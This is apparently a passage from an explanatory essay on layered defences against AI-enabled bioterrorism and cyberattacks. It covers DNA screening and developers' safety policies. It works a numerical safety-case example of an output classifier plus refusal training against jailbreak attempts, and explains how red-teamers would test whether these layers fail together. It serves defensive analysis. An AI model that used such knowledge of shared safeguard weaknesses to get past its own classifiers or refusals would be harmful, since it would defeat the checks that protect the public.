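But AI can weaken this layer too. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that fixed lists are not enough when new organisms are relatively easy to design, and that efforts to extend the lists could quickly fall behind. ScholarPeer cites an experiment in which screening tools did not reliably catch some AI-designed variants, though the researchers later fixed the gap. If better biological models help people both design weapons and get those designs past screening, the two layers do not fail independently.

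*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends combining AI safeguards with physical ones. Its priorities include removing hazardous information, filtering the inputs and outputs of biological design tools, protecting materials and equipment, and checking audit logs before DNA synthesis. The logs could help when a sequence resembles nothing on a list of known hazardous sequences, because they might still show how someone produced it.

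An attacker with a working exploit needs little beyond a computer and a network connection, so cybersecurity has no equivalent of a DNA order to screen. Its defences outside the model are prompt software updates and security teams that respond to alarms.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Preparing one could require a developer to state how the system's defensive layers depend on one another instead of assuming that they fail independently.

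Companies have already committed to some of the necessary parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, and eleven include security for the model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, but only seven commit to tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI's policy requires models with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A safety case would have to show that the safeguards together achieve this goal.

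For a hosted model with an output classifier and refusal training, the central argument might look like this, with invented numbers:

1. The attackers under consideration can send prompts but cannot obtain the weights.
2. The classifier misses at most 1% of their attempts.
3. The model's own refusals fail on at most 5% of the attempts that the classifier misses.
4. Therefore at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%, of attempts succeed.

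The third claim is a testable version of the assumption about overlap. Testers can run the same attempts against each safeguard with the other switched off and count how many get past both. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts get past the classifier, and the model answers one of those 100. The true rate at which the model answers attempts that get past the classifier is then below 5%, with 95% confidence, which supports the third claim.

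It would not support a claim of full independence. If the model's refusals also failed on 1% of all attempts, independence would mean that they failed on 1% of the attempts that beat the classifier. To show with the same confidence that this rate is no higher than 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts that beat the classifier, all of them stopped by the refusals. Only one attempt in a hundred beats the classifier, so testers would have to make about 30,000 attempts.

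Even a test with that many attempts would measure only the kinds of attack it included. Skilled attackers look for the rare prompts that defeat every layer, so red-teamers also have to attack the complete system, and the safety case should state the red-teamers' skill, time and budget. The developer should revise the safety case if evidence after release shows that the layers fail together more often than assumed.

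Some causes of failure that defences share are hard to find by testing sample prompts. If a developer uses the same definition of hazardous biology for its training filter and its classifier, a subject missing from the definition may get past both. Outside experts would have to review the definition to find the gap. Prompt tests also can't establish that attackers are unable to obtain the weights, because that depends on the company's security.

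O'Brien and colleagues, like earlier researchers, propose another kind of evidence. A model's continued lack of a dangerous capability after many kinds of tampering strongly suggests that its weights do not support the capability. For a hosted model, such evidence would support the further claim that a successful jailbreak would yield little even if the classifier failed. For an open-weight model, developers can no longer claim that the weights are private or that a classifier is working, so most of the argument has to rest on the model's inability. O'Brien and colleagues consider filtering and Circuit Breaking useful for such models, but not unbreakable.
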